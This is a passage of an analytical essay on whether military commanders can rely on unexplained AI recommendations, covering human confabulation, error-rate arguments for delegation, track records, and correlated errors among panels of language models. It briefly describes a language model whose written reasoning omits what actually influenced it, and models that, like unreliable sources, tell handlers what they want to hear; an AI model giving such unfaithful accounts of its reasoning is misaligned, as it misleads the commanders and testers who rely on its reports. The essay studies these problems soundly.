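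None of this helps the people in the convoy case, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The townspeople might still have a moral claim to know why the company left. That claim allows the officer to act before she has an explanation, since she can give them one later, but it gives her superiors a reason not to buy a system whose decisions nobody can reconstruct.

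### Explainable humans

This argument assumes that people can give the reasons that machines can't. Keith Dear, a former RAF intelligence officer with a doctorate in experimental psychology, doubts it. On the Janes podcast, he supported his remark that we first need "explainable humans" by recalling senior commanders whose decisions were black boxes to their subordinates. If anyone had pressed them for the premises and data behind an order, he said, the answers might have been "less than robust".

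Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory about what usually causes it, which an onlooker could have supplied just as well. In one study they described, passers-by compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when they asked directly whether it had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

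Dear also cited the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, who studied patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to control epilepsy. In one experiment, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. They asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel. The left hemisphere, which produced his speech, had not seen the snow, and the patient explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

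Psychologists call this *confabulation*, the sincere invention of a false account to fill a gap. A language model does something similar when the commander's email influences it but it writes about fuel trucks. But surgically divided brains are unusual, and the choice of stockings was unimportant. Neither experiment shows that a sergeant who works out an arrival time on paper, from distances and road speeds, is wrong about how he did it. Similarly, language models' traces are more informative about long calculations than about simple influences.

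Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, conclude that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. We expect people to justify their actions by describing their beliefs and aims, not their brain cells. Zerilli and colleagues think a machine's decisions need the same kind of justification rather than a description of its internal architecture. On this view, "The trucks have stayed overnight and the bridge is open" would be the right kind of answer about the convoy.

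Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, reply that a double standard is justified in some situations, and apply their argument to automated transport. One reason to be stricter with machines doesn't depend on people knowing themselves any better. When the sergeant mentions the trucks, the officer can assume a great deal that he hasn't said, such as that he wouldn't expect a convoy merely because a better camera took the picture. She can't assume this when a machine gives the same explanation, so she may reasonably ask it for more.

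### Questioning, punishing and retraining

Other defences of the double standard rely on what people can do about a human decision-maker. An inquiry can question the sergeant. He may confabulate, but his colleagues can say whether he gave the same reasons at the time, and he may admit that he was guessing. But nobody can make him forget the commander's email and forecast again, whereas the headquarters can rerun the model without the email thirty times. In this respect, the machine is easier to examine.

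The army can also punish the sergeant, which gives the townspeople somebody to hold responsible. Fear of punishment may make him more careful, though it won't prevent honest mistakes. A machine has nothing to lose, but the army can punish the people who built, bought or used it. However, the more widely authority is spread among them, the easier it is for each to blame the others.

Boothby accepts that human errors matter too, but his main reply is that people can identify, understand and forgive them, and learn from them. With AI, it may be impossible to find out what went wrong in time, or at all. This is a good argument for accounts that help engineers find faults. It is less persuasive as a general contrast between people and machines, because the stockings study suggests that people can misidentify the causes of their own decisions. Engineers can also correct every copy of a model at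 once, whereas an army has to retrain its sergeants one by one. But the engineers' correction may introduce a new fault.

People's errors are also less alike. Suppose ten border posts each need a forecast every night. Ten sergeants, one at each post, would each be wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another. A single system used at all ten posts would be wrong only 5% of the time, but it would be wrong at every post at once.

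| | Ten sergeants | One system at ten posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with a wrong forecast on an average night | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nights when five or more posts are wrong | About 1 in 600 | 1 in 20 |

The system makes half as many mistakes, but it is far more likely to fail along half the border on the same night. If the army can cope with one undefended post but not with five, it might reasonably prefer the sergeants. Real cases are less extreme, because sergeants who had the same instructor share some mistakes, and copies of a system that receive different reports won't all fail together.

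If one system is used everywhere, any fault in it is shared everywhere, which is a reason to be wary whether or not the system explains itself. An explanation would help only if it let somebody notice the fault.

### A duty to delegate

Dear went further than asking for equal treatment. He imagined an armoured vehicle with a camera system that recognises enemy soldiers. The system can't always give a reason for identifying something as a target, but neither can a soldier under fire. If it wrongly identifies people as targets less often than the soldier does and misses fewer real targets, he thinks armed forces have "a moral obligation to delegate authority" to it. He expects them to be as likely to end up in court for refusing as for delegating, perhaps sued by the mother of a civilian whom the machine would not have targeted.

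The podcast's host, Harry Kemsley, remembered a boy who ran at a patrol with a metal toy gun. The soldier on point walked up to him, cuffed him round the ear and sent him away. The reply was that one story proves little, and that people should ask what would have happened in a thousand other encounters. That is fair, but the story shows a weakness in how Dear measures success. The soldier took a risk to classify the boy correctly, and a comparison of error rates doesn't record whether a machine would have had that option.

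A lower error rate may not mean fewer errors either. Suppose soldiers check 1,000 civilians and wrongly mark 2% of them as targets, which is 20 people. A machine with a 1% error rate would wrongly mark 10 of the same 1,000, which seems to support Dear's argument. But if its speed leads the army to check 100,000 civilians, it will wrongly mark 1,000. Armies buy these systems partly for their speed, so any duty to delegate should depend on the total harm expected from using the machine, of which the error rate is only one part.

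The condition is also hard to establish. Someone has to show that the machine does better in real use, against an enemy who is trying to fool it. Evidence that it recognises soldiers better would not show that it can judge how much civilian harm an attack would justify.

The ICRC mentions a milder claim, that decision-support systems can help armed forces obey the law and reduce risks to civilians by analysing more information faster. A person would still make the decision, but the claim is a problem for anyone who thinks nobody should ever act on an unexplained recommendation. If a well-tested system warns that there are civilians in a building but gives no explanation, a commander who ignores the warning for that reason could kill them.

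### Wood's dog

Nathan Wood, whose 2024 paper argues that explanations mainly serve engineers, rejects the idea that armed forces must have explainable AI to use it responsibly. He points out that many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and that if a system operates without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission. When somebody does supervise it, a short explanation leaves out many of the factors that mattered, and a long one takes too much time in combat. Wood also describes two heat-maps published by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that looked almost the same, though one showed a network's evidence that a picture contained a husky and the other showed its evidence that the same picture contained a flute.

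He worries that explainability could become a formality. Commanders might assume that anyone trained on a similar system can operate a particular one by reading what it displays. He would prefer each system to have a handler who has trained with it from the start, as soldiers do with combat dogs. A dog's handler can't know what it is thinking but learns when it is likely to misbehave.

Wood's dog, Buddy, has at least six kinds of sniffing. One means that he suspects there is food nearby, and another means that he knows there is and hopes to reach it before Wood can stop him. Wood can tell them apart, but he doubts that a stranger could from a written description. The sniffing is "a bit faster and more frantic" when there is food, but that doesn't help someone who has never seen Buddy sniff normally.

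This is a persuasive account of how someone can responsibly rely on something she can't explain, but a forecasting system gives its handler less to learn from than Buddy gives Wood. Many times a day, Wood sees within seconds whether Buddy has found food. The officer gets one result every few nights, and she may never hear about a convoy that the system missed. A software update could also replace the system overnight with one that looks identical but fails in different ways. Wood assumes that armed forces act in good faith and test their systems thoroughly, and he sets aside systems that keep learning during use.

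An officer's familiarity with the system also doesn't help the townspeople, who can't examine her feeling that it was behaving normally. But if she has worked with the forecaster for a year and has seen it go wrong whenever the harvest begins, that familiarity may justify her in moving the company in March without an explanation. A colleague who arrived on Monday would need to ask her before doing the same.

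## Acting on a track record or on independent agreement instead

An officer who trusts the forecaster after watching it for a year is relying on a rough track record. Some writers think a proper track record should replace the demand for an explanation. Others would give the same problem to several machines and act when they agree. Either way, the officer could move the company without knowing how any machine reached its answer. But the track record would have to be long enough, and the machines being compared would have to be ones that don't all fail together.

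### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex London defended relying on a track record in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, and researchers still don't know for certain how lithium steadies people with bipolar disorder. London thinks doctors were right to use both because they had good evidence that the drugs worked.

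He also argues that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a treatment with a good explanation can still do harm. For example, patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors expected encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppress irregular beats, to save lives. In a trial, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

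London concludes that choosing an explainable system over a more accurate opaque one can lead to more deaths. But he would also limit each system to the specific tasks it has been tested on. That limit is harder to follow in war than in a hospital, because an enemy can deliberately mislead the system, for example by parking empty trucks at a depot, while a patient's heart doesn't change its rhythm to make a drug fail.

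### Grant's march and AlphaGo's move

Hill and Blair make a bolder argument about armies. In 1863, Ulysses S. Grant proposed to march his army deep into enemy territory, away from its supply lines, and attack Vicksburg from behind. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman expected a disaster but followed orders, and the city fell. Their modern example is move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in a 2016 game of Go. Experts first took the move for a mistake, but it proved pivotal.

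Hill and Blair infer that the more creative a machine's strategy is, the less a commander will understand it at first. If they are right, an army that insists on explanations will reject some of the best advice it gets.

The examples don't quite show this. Sherman understood Grant's plan and thought it would fail, which is different from being unable to follow it. Grant could also have answered the objection about supplies, since his army could take much of its food from the countryside. People also remember Vicksburg and move 37 because they worked. AlphaGo lost the fourth game of the same match, in which it played several moves that commentators correctly took for mistakes.

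According to Hill and Blair, Sherman went along because he knew and trusted Grant, and soldiers earn such trust through results. Yet Grant's earlier attempts on Vicksburg had failed, so his record at this task was poor. AlphaGo had a much better kind of record, from a huge number of games with fixed rules and a clear winner.

### How sure a commander has to be

Suppose the company is now on the northern road, and the system identifies a line of trucks as the fuel convoy and recommends firing. Destroying a real convoy gains one unit, firing on civilian trucks costs nine, and holding fire costs nothing. If the identification is right with probability *p*, the average result of firing is *p* − 9(1 − *p*). This is positive only when *p* is above 0.9. (The commander would still have her legal duty to verify the target.)

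Say the system is right 95% of the time on familiar cases, meaning ones that resemble those in its tests, and 50% of the time on unfamiliar ones. If *q* is the probability that tonight's case is familiar, the chance that the system is right is

0.95*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 0.5 + 0.45*q*,

which reaches 0.9 only when *q* is at least 0.89. The 95% record is therefore not enough by itself. She also has to be about 89% sure that these trucks, on this road and in this light, are the sort of thing the testers used.

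An account can help even someone who cares only about reliability judge whether a case is familiar. Suppose she is 80% sure that it is, and then receives an account that makes it look familiar. How much this should reassure her depends on how often she would get such an account in an unfamiliar case.

| How often such an account appears | Chance the case is familiar | Chance the system is right |
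|---|---|---|
| She receives no account | 80% | 86% |
| In 90% of familiar cases and 30% of unfamiliar ones | 92% | 92% |
| In 90% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones | 86% | 89% |
| In 90% of both | 80% | 86% |

Only the account in the second row justifies firing. That account might be a record showing that the image came from the same drone, season and stretch of road as the test images. The account in the last row is more like a fluent paragraph about fuel trucks, which a language model could write just as easily about a line of farm vehicles.

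This is awkward for Hill and Blair because a strategy that contradicts everything officers have learned probably resembles very little in the system's tests. That makes *q* low, so the track record's support for the recommendation is weakest in the cases they care about most.

### Thirty nights without a mistake

A record can also be too short. If a system fails with probability *f*, its chance of completing *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. After a perfect run, testers conventionally rule out any value of *f* that would have made the run less than 5% likely, which leaves failure rates of up to about 3/*n*. Thirty perfect trials therefore leave open a failure rate of almost 10%, which is the most that is acceptable for the decision to fire. With one failure in the thirty, the limit rises to about 15%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure.

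Moving the company needs much less evidence because, under the earlier assumptions, it was worthwhile whenever a convoy was more than 20% likely. Convoys followed 39 of the last 50 forecasts with about the same value as this one, so the true rate is probably between 65% and 87%. That record easily justifies moving the company, but it is far too weak to justify firing on the forecast alone.

These calculations assume that the system stays the same. A forecaster that issues one forecast every three nights needs three months to complete thirty trials. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy that requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. A new model may well be better, but the headquarters can't simply transfer the old model's record to it.

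A long run of successes can also consist mostly of easy cases. In The Cipher Brief's *If You Can Run a Spy, You Can Run AI*, three former intelligence officers recommend treating a language model like a human source and asking about its record on the specific kind of task. Two of them had run well-placed sources whose reports checked out for months. The sources turned out to have learned what their handlers wanted to hear and filled gaps with inference. A good record can also make people less watchful, as it may have done with the Patriot crews.

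### Advice that nobody can score

Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, objects to relying on track records mainly because much military advice is never scored as right or wrong. He thinks reliability is a reasonable standard for software that labels enemy vehicles, since somebody can in principle check the label and retrain the software if it was wrong. But even after the event, people may disagree about whether a plan or an assessment of enemy intent was sound. A plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed even though it rested on a coincidence in the data. Pfaff borrows the distinction that the economists John Kay and Mervyn King draw between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which don't.

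Acting on the convoy forecast can change whether the convoy comes. Suppose 80% of the forecasts would come true if nobody interfered, and the enemy calls off half of those convoys after seeing the company on the road. If the officer moves the company every time, a convoy will appear after only 40% of the forecasts, and a good forecaster will look poor in the log. The nights when she stays in the town don't have this problem, but those are probably the nights when she had some reason to doubt the forecast.

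Plans may be easier to score than Pfaff allows. One failed plan proves little, but an army could test a hundred machine plans and a hundred human plans in the same war games and count the wins. It would then have to show that the war games resembled the war, which may be just as hard.

Pfaff would replace reliability with what he calls *fit*. Commanders would ask whether the people, machines and data together represent the situation accurately, produce plausible explanations of it, and correct themselves as results come in. He remarks that predators don't have to catch everything they chase. Fit is a sensible standard for a headquarters that makes many small decisions and can learn from its mistakes, but it is less useful to a commander who has to decide once whether to fire. It also gives weight to plausibility, which false explanations often have too.

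### Letting machines check each other

Hill and Blair's own proposal relies on agreement and is modeled on field artillery. Before a gun fires, two people calculate the firing data separately, and the mission goes ahead only if the results match within a set tolerance. Similarly, Hill and Blair would have several independently developed AI systems work on the same problem, and they describe two gates.

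At the consensus gate, a recommendation goes forward only if the systems agree on it. At the disagreement gate, people investigate conflicting answers. This copies how gunners adjust their fire. Their first shells usually miss, and they use the size of the miss to work out what to correct. The machines would compare answers at their own speed, and a commander would see only the recommendations that passed.

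Agreement can be very strong evidence. Suppose three systems forecast whether a convoy will cross tonight, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and all three are wrong with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. A unanimous forecast is then right 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008) ≈ 98% of the time.

Now suppose that half the time the three depend on the same source of error, such as the farmer's report about the bridge, so that either all three are right or all three are wrong. They are unanimous and right with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.512 = 0.656, and unanimous and wrong with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104. A unanimous answer is now right only 86% of the time.

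| How often the three share one source of error | How often they all agree | How often a unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 52% | 98% |
| 21% of the time | 62% | 92% |
| Half the time | 76% | 86% |
| Always | 100% | 80% |

A commander who needs to be 90% sure could act on a unanimous recommendation in the first two rows but not in the others. Seeing that the systems usually agree won't tell her which row applies, because shared errors also produce frequent agreement.

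The comparison with artillery has a few limits. Two people who start from the same wrong target location will calculate matching data for the wrong place. A gunner can see where a shell landed, but an officer whose three forecasters disagree learns only that at least one is wrong. Plans are even harder to compare, since two good plans may have nothing in common and their differences can't be measured against a tolerance in metres.

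The consensus gate would also tend to stop the strategies that Hill and Blair want commanders to accept. If only one of three systems had proposed Grant's march, the plan would have gone to a person for review, and a reviewer who shared Sherman's objections might have rejected it.

### Machines that make the same mistakes

The table's middle rows are close to what researchers have measured in language models. They use a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when models err independently and 1 when they always err together. Sharing one source of error half the time gives a correlation of 0.5. A panel of *n* models with average correlation ρ is worth about

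*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten models acting as judges, grading the output of other systems. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates a correlation of about 0.52 among five models that sorted software, which makes them worth about 1.6 independent models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent judges, and their majority vote was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been with independent errors.

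Adding models doesn't solve this, because the formula's result can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.21, a thousand models would be worth fewer than five independent ones, and at 0.52, fewer than two. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified model of correlated errors: the error rate levels off above zero no matter how many models vote.

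A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the test questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote selects the most common answer even when only a few models have the right one.

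Buying better or different kinds of models may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among those that share a developer or a basic design. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that errors are also correlated between language models and another kind of grading system. Hill and Blair's suggestion to use different algorithms or training data is reasonable, but somebody would have to check that the systems' errors differed.

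*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement across models can pick out correct solutions better than software trained to grade each step of the reasoning. But no measure of agreement can detect the cases where every model gives the same wrong answer. The paper calls the probability of such cases the "shared-error floor".

Most of this research used exam questions and grading tasks, so the numbers may not apply to convoys. Military systems might be more independent if they used different sensors, or less so if they all relied on the same patrol reports. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of cases with trusted answers to find out which mistakes the judges share. The officer's staff could do this by running all three systems on data from fifty past nights and counting how often they were wrong on the same nights.

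They would also need to know which reports each system had used, so relying on agreement requires provenance, even if nobody asks how the systems reasoned. The reasoning can help too. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports better results from examining several models' reasoning than from counting their answers. If all three systems rely on the farmer, a drone flight over the bridge would be a much better check than a fourth system.

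### Who would keep the record

A track record exists only if someone tests the system and records the results. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon can't currently do this on the scale it needs. In May 2025, Defence Secretary Hegseth cut the staff of its operational test office roughly in half, and the office has since stopped overseeing nearly 100 programmes. A smaller office for responsible AI took on much of the work but also lost staff. The department therefore relies heavily on tests that the sellers provide.

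Chaudhry works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the risks of AI, and the article is an appeal for more money for testing. But the Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, openly reported in January 2026 that Hegseth had included testing and evaluation among the barriers to AI that "we are blowing up".

Other officials are trying to build more capacity for testing. Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit has requested a system to test models, as companies release them, against the needs of particular missions. Somebody would also have to write those tests. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* notes that the department's testing guidelines lack a set of benchmarks for military tasks.

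The public record for the Maven Smart System is thin. The latest public figures come from evaluations by an Army corps in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Both rates are below the 90% needed in the example of the trucks, though identifying an object is only one step towards a strike. Maven may have improved a great deal since then, but Kane and Chaudhry say that nobody outside the programme can tell. This isn't one of Pfaff's mysteries, because the department could test every new version on the same few hundred labelled images and compare its answers with the analysts'.

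Some officers would test AI the way the army tests people. The US Army War College gave four commercial models the oral examination it gives its students, and no faculty member on the panels failed any of them. That is impressive, but examiners questioning a colonel about strategy can assume basic skills such as map reading, and an AI system may lack them. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, found that a different system, Donovan, was weak in calculation and in reasoning about geography.

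Colonel Joshua Glonek proposes a longer trial. According to a summary of his opinion article, *AI is Entering Defense Workflows*, the Pentagon should treat an AI system like a new officer and trust it with high-stakes decisions only after people have observed and tested it. He wants a secure "visual workbench" where analysts can watch systems work step by step, compare several models on the same data, and retest them as models and conditions change. The summary comes from Bluescape, which sells a digital workspace for comparing models and so has a commercial reason to promote the idea.

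Glonek is right that one certificate at the start is not enough, but testing a model differs from testing a new officer. A commander can learn a lot about a lieutenant from a few exercises because she has known many lieutenants, but a model may fail in ways that no lieutenant would. However, her staff could quickly test the convoy forecaster on a thousand past nights and repeat the test after every update, which they couldn't do with a lieutenant. They would need to have kept the original reports from each night and recorded whether a convoy came.
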